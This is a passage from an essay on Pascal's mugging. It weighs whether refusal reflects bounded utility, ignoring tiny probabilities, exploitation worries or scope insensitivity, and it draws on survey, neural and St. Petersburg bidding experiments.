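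Mowshowitz (2017), in *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, refuses for a different reason. He thinks the chance that the stranger is genuine is far higher than five in a googolplex, but he still keeps his money. He argues that muggers carry guns because people hand over cash to someone with a gun, and that paying strangers who quote large numbers would likewise encourage strangers to quote them. So he chooses a general policy, which treats 3^^^3 and 3^^^^3 alike when the only source for the number is the person asking for money. He does pay when the sky opens, because nobody would put on a display like that to earn five dollars, so paying for it doesn't encourage ordinary liars.

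This is a believable account of why people refuse, and it explains why they would change their minds when the sky opens. It is less successful at justifying refusal for someone with unbounded utility. One commenter objected that all the losses from being exploited occur in the real world, where a tiny chance of a googolplex lives outweighs them. If paying once attracted a million more false muggers, paying them all would cost only $5 million. Another thought that anyone who really valued lives this way would keep paying and try desperately to raise more money.

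Mowshowitz answered that his choice is correlated with the choices of people in other worlds, including those who might one day build the simulations, so there are astronomical stakes on his side too. But he also said that, before he meets the mugger, he considers a genuine offer without evidence very unlikely, so he is partly relying on the explanation that probabilities fall as promises grow.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

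*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (Sotala, 2015) argues that a common justification for maximising expected value, that your results tend towards the average over many bets, doesn't apply to bets that would almost certainly never pay off in your lifetime. Suppose someone offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives and you put the chance that they will do it at 10⁻²¹. If you accepted one such offer every second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion offers, the chance that none would pay off is 0.999999999998. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a possible payoff if you would expect it to happen less than once across all the bets of that kind you could take in your life.

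In his example, a life lasts 1,000 units of time. One action takes five units, succeeds one time in 100 and has an expected utility of 20 per attempt. You can do it 200 times and expect two successes, so you count its full value of 4,000. Another action takes three units and has an unimaginably large expected utility, but it succeeds only once in 10¹⁴ attempts. You would expect about 3 × 10⁻¹² successes in your lifetime, so you count its value as zero.

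Once per lifetime is too high a threshold, as Sotala admitted, because anyone who used it would not wear a seat belt. He had no principled way of choosing a lower one. A reader proposed an "Inverse Lottery" to profit from anyone who followed the rule. Ten thousand people take tickets, and each receives $1 except for one, chosen at random, who has to pay $20,000. A ticket loses about a dollar on average, but a follower of the rule who expected to be offered only one would ignore the risk and take it. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that we routinely guard or insure against risks of one in a million. The threshold should presumably be lower than that, but the range between one in a million and the odds of a typical mugging is enormous.

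Wherever the threshold is, behaviour changes abruptly there. The reader who proposed the Inverse Lottery also imagined an almost infinitely bad event and a lifespan of 80 years. Preventing the event takes over your life if it happens every 79.99 years, but you do nothing if it happens every 80.01 years. Someone else considered phasing the discount in gradually, but realised that if the event is bad enough, this only moves the jump to rarer events.

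Ignoring small probabilities also gives different results depending on how you divide up the outcomes. Suppose an unhealthy diet gives you a one-in-a-million chance of catching each of a million diseases. You might ignore every one of them, although the chance of catching at least one is about 63% if they are independent. We could group similar outcomes together, but then we need a rule for what counts as similar. Someone who described outcomes as finely as the exact order of two shuffled packs of cards would ignore every possible outcome, because each would be so improbable. Grouping outcomes by how good they are avoids this, provided we can say how close in value two outcomes must be to belong together.

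### Fixing the odds

The simplest way to change the story is to stipulate the probability, as jsteinhardt did with his 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of the worst possible thing. If you accept the stipulation, you can no longer refuse on the grounds that large promises are less credible. You can't appeal to cancellation either, if the figure is what remains after subtracting the chance of the opposite result. You could still refuse because your utility is bounded or because you ignore chances that small.

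Getting people to accept the stipulation is difficult. In 2022, in a discussion of Paul Christiano's proof against unbounded utility, one commenter tried to work out by introspection why the possibility of a universe with 3^^^3 people doesn't dominate our actions. The reason seemed to be doubt about how you could ever learn that so many happy people depended on your choice, more than certainty that no such universe exists or the idea that utility reaches its maximum at the scale of the cosmos. Christiano asked why we couldn't learn it the same way we might learn that 10¹⁰⁰ future people depend on us, and the commenter agreed that we could. For Christiano, by contrast, a universe of size 10³⁰ might matter twice as much as one of size 10²⁰, or hardly any more, but not 10¹⁰ times as much.

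One of them traced the reaction to doubt about the facts and the other to a limit on how much he cares, while Mowshowitz was worried about exploitation. Introspection is a poor guide to causes, and these are only a few people who enjoy arguing about the puzzle. But AlexMennen claimed that bounded utility is nearly everyone's real reason for refusing, and these reports count against any single diagnosis. He cited Yudkowsky's unease about paying for a 10⁹/3^^^3 chance of saving 3^^^3 lives, arguing that someone who valued all the lives equally would be glad to pay. Yudkowsky's unease may have been about the belief rather than the price, since the person in his story is staring at a hole in the sky and is still certain that the mugger is lying.

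We can remove the worry about exploitation by replacing the mugger with a lottery that has known odds and no owner who profits from it. A ticket would give Pascal a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ extra happy days in exchange for one happy day, as in Bostrom's dialogue. If he trusts the lottery and still declines, the likely explanations are that his utility is bounded or that he ignores such small chances.

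An offer with better odds and a smaller demand would help to separate these two explanations. Take the bounded function from earlier, u(n) = n/(n + 10,000), and suppose that Pascal expects 10,000 more happy days. For a one-in-a-million chance of an unlimited number of extra days, he would give up as much as 0.02 of a day, or about half an hour. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances would give up nothing. Odds of 10⁻¹⁶ are too low for this test, because the bounded Pascal would give up less than a fifth of a millionth of a second. We could also replace the single prize with a million different prizes, each equally good but a million times less likely. Someone with bounded utility would value both offers equally, but someone who ignores small chances might lose interest in the second.

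A lottery still has to be believable, and it is hard to see who could deliver 10¹⁸ days, which is more than two quadrillion years.

### A mugging with realistic numbers

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), makes the stakes more believable. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and will finish one in time only if it gets another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion, and the part about the brewery a chance of one in a million if the plague is real. The chance that both are true is therefore 10⁻¹⁵. The Earth may stay habitable for a billion years with a billion people alive at a time, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives,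 so the pint saves ten lives on average.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out before the billion years are up, and he and the mugger agree to divide the benefit by 100. This leaves a tenth of a life. Pascal buys the pint after the mugger works this out as 200 days, though by the mugger's own figure of 20,000 days in a life it should be 2,000.

The leverage penalty doesn't give Pascal a reason to refuse. Yudkowsky's version, which allows for some shared responsibility, caps the prior probability that one person decides the fate of N others at 100/N. For 10¹⁶ people the cap is 10⁻¹⁴, and Pascal's 10⁻¹⁵ is below it. If he wants to refuse because the story is improbable, he has to argue on other grounds that 10⁻¹⁵ is too high.

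A bound on utility explains the refusal only if it is very low. Suppose Pascal would pay up to £1 million to save one stranger's life. If he refuses to pay £2 for a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving humanity's whole future, that future is worth at most £2 × 10¹⁵ to him, the same as two billion lives at £1 million each. That is about a quarter of the people alive today. His bound might be that low, but he might also just care less about people who don't exist yet, which is different from having bounded utility.

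Exploitation is a good explanation of a refusal in the pub, since the mugger gets a free drink. Balfour then gives a case without exploitation. The mugger tells Pascal that from now on everything Pascal does will be a mugging, because any action might affect humanity's survival. If Pascal drives to the shop near an important diplomatic building, he is slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a treaty against nuclear war. Pascal answers with a story in which the other shop's bright orange packaging makes some future leader more impulsive, and suggests treating the risks as equal. The mugger replies that having a story for each shop doesn't make the probabilities equal. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ in probability is worth one life in expectation.

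Nobody profits from Pascal's choice of shop, so a wish to avoid exploitation can't explain why people ignore such risks. The idea that the risks cancel out is more plausible here than in the mugging, because nobody can say which route is more dangerous. But the risks would still have to cancel almost exactly.

### Ordinary odds and a rising stake

In 2017 AlexMennen gave a case that involves no tiny probabilities. He asked readers to choose between a future civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives and a gamble with a 10% chance of a civilisation of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If utility is proportional to the number of people, the gamble has ten times the expected utility. He thought almost everyone would refuse it, though he had no survey to cite.

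He accepted that concern might be nearly proportional over the small range that one person can affect, so that saving 20,000 birds is worth about ten times as much as saving 2,000. He objected to assuming that this proportionality continues without end. In another of his cases, you can live a normal life for n more years, or live through the next year and then repeat it n times, with your memory wiped each time. He expected nearly everyone to choose the normal life, even if the next year would be better than average. If he is right, the utility of a life isn't the sum of the utilities of its years.

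Neither case shows that utility is bounded. Suppose your utility is the number of zeros in the population figure, with extinction at 0. This function is unbounded, yet you would choose the safe civilisation, with a utility of 100, over the gamble, with an expected utility of only 10.2. But you would prefer a 10% chance of 10¹⁰⁰¹ people, which has an expected utility of 100.1, to the safe civilisation. To test for a bound, we have to hold the chance at 10% and keep raising the population. If you would refuse the gamble however large the population, no population is worth more than ten times as much to you as the safe one, and your utility is bounded above.

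One reader objected that people might be avoiding extinction rather than the loss of population. AlexMennen answered that we can always choose populations large enough to outweigh a fixed penalty for extinction. People may also prefer the safe option because it is certain. To test this, we can halve both chances, offering a 50% chance of the safe civilisation against a 5% chance of the larger one, with extinction otherwise. Someone who maximises expected utility will make the same choice as before.

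The table below shows what each explanation predicts if it alone explains why someone who values every life or happy day equally refuses to pay.

| Reason for refusing the mugger | The sky opens | Stipulated tiny chance | Impersonal lottery at the same odds | The pint in the pub | 10% chance of a larger population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility is bounded | Pays once the story is likely enough | Refuses if the chance is small enough for the bound | Refuses on the same condition | Refuses only if the bound is very low | Refuses any increase if the safe population has over a tenth of the maximum utility |
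| Probability falls as the stake rises | Pays, but still disbelieves | Pays | Buys a ticket | Buys the pint | Gambles if the increase is large enough |
| Opposite possibilities cancel | Refuses unless the mugger also seems more honest | Pays if the chance is net of the opposite result | Buys a ticket | Refuses if buying is as likely to do harm | Gambles if the increase is large enough |
| Paying invites exploitation | Pays | Refuses if someone profits from asking | Buys a ticket | Refuses | Gambles if the increase is large enough |
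| Tiny probabilities count as zero | Pays once the chance is above the threshold | Refuses if the chance is below the threshold | Refuses on the same condition | Refuses if the threshold is above 10⁻¹⁵ | Gambles if the increase is large enough |

A bound leads to a different choice from all the other explanations only in the last column. The lottery rules out most of them but can't alone distinguish a bound from a habit of ignoring tiny probabilities, and a refusal in the pub is compatible with almost any of the explanations. The lottery and the population gamble are more informative together. Suppose you would always give up a safe population, however large, for a 10% chance of some larger one, but would refuse a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of any prize, however large, in a lottery you trust. Then you are refusing the lottery because you ignore the chance of winning, not because the prizes have stopped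 getting better.

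## Experiments on feeling: whether concern levels off as stakes grow

One reason to think people's utility is bounded is psychological and goes back to Cramér. A brain has a limited number of neurons, and each can fire only so fast, so there must be a strongest feeling a person can have about anything. If a thousand deaths already come close to producing it, a million can't feel much worse, and neither can 3^^^^3. On this view, it is no surprise that 3^^^^3 lives didn't feel to Yudkowsky as if they were really at stake.

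To get from here to bounded utility, we need two premises. One is that there is a limit to how strongly a person can feel, which few people would dispute. The other is that choices follow feeling, so that an outcome's utility is how strongly the person would feel about it. If both are true, no outcome can have more than a certain utility, and preventing a small enough chance of 3^^^^3 deaths isn't worth five dollars.

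Psychologists and economists have found that stated concern, or willingness to pay, rises far less than the number of lives or animals at stake, and they call this scope insensitivity.

### Paying to save birds

A much-cited experiment came out of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to base their damages claim partly on contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay to protect something that has no market price. The company hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to investigate the method. Exxon had an interest in showing that the method was unreliable, but Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that the company put no pressure on them.

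In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area the most their household would agree to pay each year to prevent the deaths of migrating birds. They explained that ducks, geese and cranes die in uncovered ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent this, but oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Each person saw one of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in whether the nets would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

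The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 in all three versions. Each version had between 281 and 288 usable answers, and some people offered over $1,000, so the survey could easily have missed a modest rise. The team calculated that the small increase in one of their statistical models would have needed about 1,000 people per version to be significant. But if people had valued the birds in proportion to their number, the average would have risen from $80 to $8,000.

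Payments are an imperfect measure of how much people care. Few households could spend $8,000 a year on ducks, so limited incomes alone would make payments level off. Respondents also read that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1 percent" of the 8.5 million in the flyway and that 200,000 were "about 2 percent". Both may have sounded like a small share. Defenders of contingent valuation argue that careful survey design can solve many of the method's problems.

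Suppose we treat the averages as utilities anyway, with 0 for saving no birds. A 90% chance of saving 200,000 birds would then have an expected utility of 0.9 × 88 = 79.2, which is less than the 80 for saving 2,000 birds for certain. Someone with this utility function would therefore choose the certain 2,000. Nobody offered the shoppers that choice, but it is hard to believe that many would have chosen the same way.

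The team's other survey, about centres that would limit the damage from oil spills, fits a utility function even less well. Some people valued local centres that could deal only with small spills, and others valued a plan that added regional centres for large ones. The 275 people asked about small spills offered $144 on average, while the 282 asked about all spills offered $95, although the larger plan included everything in the smaller one. The gap was marginally significant in one of the team's two tests on the raw answers and highly significant in the other. A bounded utility function can flatten as protection increases, but it can't fall for anyone who wants more protection, so a function of that kind didn't produce these answers.

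### Lives saved and lives at risk

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) held the number of lives saved constant and varied the number in danger. In one study, 162 students at the University of Oregon read about Rwandan refugees in Zaire dying of a water-borne disease. A small country could send a plane with equipment that would purify enough water to keep about 1,500 victims alive each day. The students considered sending it to camps of 11,000 people and to camps of 250,000.

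On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who mistakenly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the senses. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that the brighter a light already is, the more of an increase it takes for anyone to notice the difference. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later fitted many such results with a power law, in which the strength of a sensation is proportional to the stimulus raised to some exponent, usually less than one. An earlier study of how people perceive the death tolls of wars had found an exponent of 0.32. With that exponent,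 a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues put it at three times, which would take an exponent of 0.5.)

Under these laws, however, feeling has no ceiling. With an exponent of 0.32, the perceived size of a war roughly doubles every time the death toll rises ninefold, and Fechner's logarithmic law has no upper limit either. Like Cramér's square root, both laws imply that each additional death adds less than the one before, but a mugger can overcome that with a bigger number. To make up for a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, he would have to multiply the death toll by 10⁵⁰, because 10⁵⁰ to the power of 0.32 is 10¹⁶. A threat of 3^^^^3 deaths far exceeds that increase. The power law presumably breaks down somewhere, since the brain is finite, but the data on wars don't show where.

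The numbing also depends heavily on how the deaths are presented. When researchers in the war study gave the same casualties per day instead of per war, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99, so perceived size was almost proportional to the number of dead.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found a similar change in another of their studies. They asked 165 students to imagine running a charitable foundation and to say how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. The treatments were for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year and appeared on separate pages. About 65% of the students set a higher requirement for the deadlier diseases, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 lives. Another 28% required the same number of lives whatever the disease, with a median of only 100.

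The same students then compared three proposals side by side. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000 victims, another 15,000 of the 160,000, and another 20,000 of the 290,000. Only about 16% now ranked the proposals by the proportion of victims saved. Most ranked them by the number of lives saved, but the paper's percentages add up to 110, so the exact share is uncertain.

Some people keep the numbed judgement even when they see the comparison directly. In a study of 54 economics students, two programmes would each save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. When asked whether it was better to save lives in the smaller or the larger camp, 44% chose the smaller and 42% had no preference. But even 22 students who said it made no difference had, as a group, rated the small-camp programme higher when they compared each programme separately with unrelated projects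 on jobs and roads. With so few students, that result was only borderline significant. If the difference is real, their ratings conflicted with their stated view that camp size didn't matter.

### Valuing by feeling and by calculation

In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) looks back on this kind of research and finds "profound incoherence" in the way people value lives. We go to great lengths to protect a single person in danger, but we value the same person's life much less when a larger tragedy threatens many others. According to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, compassion soon levels off as the number of victims grows, and in some cases it declines.

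Among these findings, an asymptote is the closest match to the upper bound that the argument needs. The decline in compassion, however, makes it hard to treat compassion as utility, because a person whose utility declined in the same way would sometimes prefer to save fewer people.

Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich's *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) proposed an explanation that distinguishes valuing something by feeling from valuing it by calculation. When people went by feeling, they distinguished between some of a thing and none, but further increases made little difference, so value was nearly a step function of quantity. When people calculated, their valuations responded more evenly to each increase.

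In one of their studies, the monetary value of a gift mattered less when the gift was music books, which arouse some feeling, than when it was cash. Gilad Feldman and a colleague, Tam, repeated this study in 2021. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists theirs as the only attempt to replicate *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* and classes the overall outcome as mixed. The difference between books and cash reappeared, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 2% in the original. So the contrast between feeling and calculation is probably real in this case, but much weaker than a step function suggests.

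*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* argues that feeling is better suited to ranking things than to rating them, and that this helps explain scope insensitivity. If that is right, feelings are very weak evidence about whether utility is bounded. The functions u(n) = n and u(n) = n/(n + 10,000) rank every number of happy days in the same order. They differ only in the size of the gaps between outcomes, which we would need to know to tell which function a person has.

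### Why the limit on feeling can move

The point at which concern levels off seems to depend on what people are used to. A British Academy article suggests that we judge a death toll by comparing it with others we have come across. Most fatal events kill very few people, so an increase from 5 deaths to 50 moves an event past many others we remember, while an increase from 50,000 to 500,000 moves it past hardly any. This model predicts that sensitivity will differ between countries. People in the United Kingdom, who are not used to mass deaths, should find a medium-sized disaster especially shocking.

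Recordings from single neurons show a similar dependence on context. In *Range-adapting representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2009), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa studied monkeys choosing between juices offered in varying amounts. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, fired faster the more valuable a juice was to the monkey. When the range of values was wider, the firing rate rose less steeply with value, so roughly the same range of firing rates covered both wide and narrow ranges of value.

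For example, a neuron might fire between 0 and 50 times a second. If the best offer is two drops of juice, each drop adds 25 to the rate. If the best offer is ten drops, each adds only 5. The neuron reaches its maximum in both cases, but ten drops are still better than two, and a monkey offered both will take the ten. The maximum limits how finely the neuron can distinguish the options available at one time, but not how good an option can be.

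This makes it hard to derive a refusal from the limits of the brain. If someone's neurons were adapted to everyday amounts, 3^^^^3 lives would feel much like any other very large number. If the neurons could adapt to a range that included 3^^^^3 lives, the five dollars would no longer register. But nobody has recorded neurons while a subject weighed stakes like these, and findings about drops of juice may not carry over to the fate of other people.

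In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offered an evolutionary explanation of why happiness might work this way. In their model, happiness guides an animal towards choices that improve its chances of reproducing. Happiness has a fixed maximum and minimum, and the animal can't distinguish options whose expected happiness is too similar. Natural selection then favours a happiness function that concentrates its limited range on the outcomes of choices the animal is likely to face. In the simplest case, every outcome above some threshold brings maximum happiness and every outcome below it brings the minimum.

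The threshold also shifts as expectations change, so an animal gets used to good fortune and then needs something better to be equally happy. Happiness adjusts in this way because a fixed scale would be a poor guide to outcomes that vary widely. Rayo and Becker assume from the start that happiness is bounded, so the model can't be evidence that it is. The bound also doesn't apply to reproductive success, which happiness helps the animal pursue.

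### From bounded feeling to bounded utility

Suppose that feeling does have a fixed ceiling. Let f(n) = n/(n + 10,000) be how strongly someone feels about saving n lives, on a scale from 0 to 1. If their utility is equal to f, it is bounded. But utility could depend on feeling in some other way. For instance, it could be

f/(1 − f) = n/10,000,

which is proportional to the number of lives and has no upper limit. A bounded feeling can therefore carry all the information that an unbounded utility function needs, provided the person can detect arbitrarily small differences in it.

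Real people can't feel arbitrarily small differences. If the smallest difference this person can feel is 0.01, then saving a million lives (f = 0.990) feels the same as saving any larger number, and feeling alone would leave them indifferent between saving a million people and saving a billion. Almost nobody is indifferent, because we can read the two numbers and see which is larger. Someone can also learn a short rule, such as "twice as many lives saved is twice as good", and apply it to 3^^^^3 lives without feeling anything in proportion. A finite brain can represent this rule without a separate level of feeling for each number.

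A calculation may not move anyone to act unless they also feel something about the result, but the feeling doesn't have to be proportional to the stakes. If you have worked out that one vaccine will save a thousand lives and another a million, you need only enough motivation to choose the second. You don't need a thousand times the motivation it would take to choose saving a thousand lives over saving one. Yudkowsky says elsewhere that he values life without an upper limit, even though 3^^^^3 deaths didn't feel real to him.

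The researchers who documented the numbing mostly regard it as a mistake. Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2013), in *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, conclude that we can't rely on our feelings to respond properly to genocide, and that we need laws and institutions based on reasoned analysis of our obligations. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues assume that saving 200 lives is worth twice as much as saving 100 in the same circumstances, which no experiment of theirs could have established. Someone who thinks, as jsteinhardt did, that a utility function only describes what a person wants could reply that numbed judgements are part of that description.

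The reply is most convincing for judgements that survive reflection, such as those of the 44% who still preferred to save refugees in the smaller camp. Yet those students endorsed a preference for helping a larger share of the people in danger, which is different from a limit on how much lives can matter. In the other cases, a clearer presentation removed much of the numbing. If the flat response came from the students' utility functions, it is puzzling that placing the same kinds of proposals side by side changed it so much.

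A forum commenter has suggested another reason to distrust the intuition to refuse. Many of our intuitions come from what has been rewarded in our own lives. Saving a thousand people might bring a warm glow and some prestige, but it can't bring billions of times the reward of eating a chocolate bar. Intuitions learned from such rewards will steer us away from long shots with enormous benefits to others, because those are bad bets for us personally. The commenter noted that Peter Singer would discount intuitions with this origin, whereas Robin Hanson might answer that we overrate morality relative to our other desires.

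If this is how the intuition arises, limited feeling may well lead people to refuse the mugger even if their utility is unbounded. A person hears an enormous number, feels roughly what they would feel about any disaster, thinks the story is absurd and keeps the money. They haven't weighed the number, so we can't infer from the refusal how much weight they would give it.

The experiments can't rule out a bound either, because none of them involves numbers on the mugger's scale. Someone with the bounded utility function u(n) = n/(n + 10²⁰) would treat 200,000 birds as almost exactly 100 times as valuable as 2,000. So even if respondents in every study had given perfectly proportional answers, their concern could still level off at numbers far larger than any they considered.

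### One life and many lives

A limit on feeling restricts how much one person can feel at one time, and the mugger's offers don't exceed it. Bostrom's mugger promises Pascal 10¹⁸ extra happy days, none of which has to be happier than those he has already had. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens 3^^^^3 people, none of whom has to suffer more than a human being can. If the values of days or lives add up, limiting the value of each one doesn't limit the total. For example, if each life can be worth at most F, N lives can be worth as much as N × F, which has no limit as N grows.

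So to bound utility, we have to say something about how days and lives add up. AlexMennen's case of the repeated year argued against simply adding up the years of one life. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* discusses a gap that a reader called mhampton had pointed out in the writer's earlier argument, which was that each additional person adds less utility than the last, up to a limit. That limit protects against a mugger who promises to create countless happy copies of Alice, but not against one who promises a single copy with an astronomically good life, unless there is also a limit to how good one life can be.

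Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher who defends fanaticism, finds it at least a little plausible that individuals should in effect have bounded utility functions when only their own good is at stake. He finds this not at all plausible in the moral case, partly because it would lead to something like the Egyptology objection, in which facts about ancient Egypt affect what we ought to do now. He accepts that Pascal's Wager succeeds in the moral case. He suspects that someone who maximises expected value could still avoid the mugging by taking better account of the mugger's strategy, but admits he has no concrete proposal.

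There is a good reason to treat your own future differently from other people's lives. You might decide that after a billion years you would have done nearly everything you wanted to, and nobody else could reasonably complain if you then cared little about living longer. But when other people's lives are at stake, each person has as much to lose as if they alone were in danger. A bound on the value of your own future would let Bostrom's Pascal keep his wallet, but it would not help him against Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens other people.

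Cramér's point about pleasure is therefore most plausible for benefits to oneself, while the experiments with birds and refugees are about concern for others. Combining them makes the case for a bound look stronger than it is, because a weak response to strangers' suffering isn't evidence that a strong response would be wrong.

### Imagined utopias

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies on introspection instead of experiments. The writer cites Vann McGee's argument that a series of bets can exploit anyone with unbounded utility, but doesn't find it fully satisfying because it needs infinitely many bets. The writer then imagines an ideal world and keeps adding improvements, whether more happy people or one person who is extremely happy. Each improvement seems to matter less than the last, and the whole seems to approach an optimum. If the writer cared only about the number of paper clips in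 the universe, by contrast, there would always be room for more, and the thousandth improvement would be worth as much as the first. Imagined dystopias also seem to stop getting worse at some point.

The writer allows that other people's values may differ. One reader found the argument the most persuasive part of the post, and agreed that over a finite time a person might reach a point where they feel constant pleasure and have everything they want. But the reader wondered whether this intuition merely reflected the hedonic treadmill, our tendency to get used to improvements and return to our usual level of happiness. If so, the intuition might overlook ways outcomes could keep getting better or, especially, worse.

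Diminishing returns don't guarantee a bound. Suppose each improvement to a utopia adds half as much value as the one before, starting with 1. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds 2. If the improvements instead add 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually exceeds any given number. It is about 5.2 after a hundred improvements. Someone imagining a utopia would feel returns diminish in both cases, and probably no one can tell by introspection which series describes their own values.

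Our imagination is also limited. We picture a happy civilisation of 10¹² people much as we picture one of 10¹⁵, so the mental image would stop improving even for someone who valued every life equally. We would need a gamble like AlexMennen's to find out whether that person's utility levels off as well.

Another reader asked where the bound was, since one low enough to matter in practice looked like scope insensitivity and one as high as the numbers written with Knuth's arrows would make no practical difference. The writer placed it above what they hope humanity will achieve if superintelligent AI goes well, but not wildly higher. That answer is reasonable, because the reader had overlooked the large gap between the two options. If you value a life two million times as much as $5, a ceiling of 10⁵⁰ lives would hardly affect your ordinary choices, but you would still turn down any mugger whose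 story you consider less likely than about one in 2 × 10⁵⁶.

The same reader thought that a bound on utility would eventually make life miserable. As people neared the maximum, they would care less and less about each new thing until they were too jaded to care about anything, a state the reader called "utility death". The reader expected that if we can solve the problem of death, we can solve this one too.

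This objection confuses utility with feeling. Someone close to maximum utility, with a billion happy days ahead, would take almost no risk to get another, but could enjoy that extra day as much as any other when it came.

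## Experiments on choice: what people pay for long-shot gambles

In the standard theory, a person's choices determine their utilities, so we should learn more about utility from what people pay for gambles than from what they feel. In the St. Petersburg game, the prize doubles with every toss before the first head. Someone with a ceiling on their utility should care little about further doubling once the prize brings them close to that ceiling, so the game is a possible test for one. Several teams have offered people the game, some for real money. People bid very little, but their bids don't show where a ceiling is, or even that there is one.

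### What people bid

Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, gave 20 Duke University students $5 or $10 one week before an auction, so that the money would feel like their own. The students then bid for a single play of a game that paid $1 if the first heads came on the first toss, $2 if it came on the second, $4 if it came on the third, and so on. A student did best under the auction's rules by bidding exactly what the game was worth to them. The median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people said what they would pay if the game were for sale. Their median answer was $1.50, and three-quarters offered $2 or less, though answers went as high as $50,000.

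Hayden and Platt also asked for bids on games with a maximum prize. With a maximum of $8, the game pays $2.50 on average, and with a maximum of $32,768 it pays $8.50. The median bid was $1.50 or $2 at every maximum they tried.

Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) set the prices themselves in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*. At the University of Magdeburg, they offered 30 people nine coin-toss games, the first limited to one toss, the second to two, and so on up to nine. The prize was €2 if the first heads came on the first toss, €4 if it came on the second, and doubled with each further toss. A player who never got heads received nothing. A game of up to N tosses therefore pays N euros on average, and they charged 25 cents less. Participants decided whether to buy each game, then carried out one randomly chosen decision with their own money. For the one-toss game, 87% were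 willing to pay the €0.75. Only 53% would pay €4.75 for five tosses, and 17% would pay €8.75 for nine. The nine-toss game has a top prize of €512, but a buyer loses money about 88% of the time.

Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, varied the maximum prize between groups to find out when larger prizes stop raising bids. Students in Granada bid their own money in auctions for a game that started at €1. The median bid was €1.10 when the maximum was €16 and €1.58 when it was €32. Beyond that, none of the differences was statistically significant, although the median reached €2 for a maximum of €1,024. A survey in a student restaurant in Hannover found a similar pattern, with a median offer of €3 for maximums of €32, €50, €100 and €1,000. These offers were hypothetical and probably too high, since only 19 of the 99 people who had valued the game at €5 or more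 bought it when interviewers then offered it for €5.

Neugebauer concludes that people ignore outcomes with a probability below 1 in 32. A ceiling on utility could also explain why the bids stop rising, but nobody has a ceiling as low as this explanation requires. He points out that winning €32 would have to be as pleasant as winning unlimited wealth.

### Other reasons to bid low

Some people may doubt that the experimenter can pay. Cox and colleagues calculate that if the bank has at most about $33.6 million, the standard game is worth only $26. But this doubt can't explain bids below $2. Someone who cared only about the average payout would have bid $2 in Hayden and Platt's game even if they thought the bank could pay no more than $4. Only 8 of the participants' 254 optional comments mentioned limited funds or a suspected trick.

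A much larger group, 105 of the 254, wrote about the chance of getting a particular result. One person who bid $8 explained that this gave them a 12.5% chance of at least breaking even. Hayden and Platt suggest that people estimate the median payout instead of the average. Half of all games pay $1 and the rest pay at least $2, so any amount between $1 and $2 is a median, whether the maximum prize is $8 or $32,768. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that both experts and novices bid in line with a similar rule, in which a bidder offers the prize for a game of the expected length, two tosses. Like people who follow Armstrong's median rule, people who bid in either of these ways would turn down a mugger whatever their utility function.

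Hayden and Platt also argue that the unlimited game has no expected value, so a low bid is not paradoxical. This can't fully explain the low bids, because people bid just as little for the games with a maximum prize, which do have an expected value.

Ordinary diminishing returns lead to low bids too. Suppose someone's utility is the base-2 logarithm of the prize, and they can play for up to ten tosses, with $1,024 for ten tails in a row. The possible prizes of $1, $2, $4 and so on up to $1,024 have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. The expected utility of the game is

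½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 2 + … + 1/1,024 × 9 + 1/1,024 × 10 = 1 − 1/1,024,

which is almost exactly the utility of $2. The game pays $6 on average. If the maximum is $8 instead, it is worth $1.83 to this person, and if the maximum is $32,768 it is still worth only $2.

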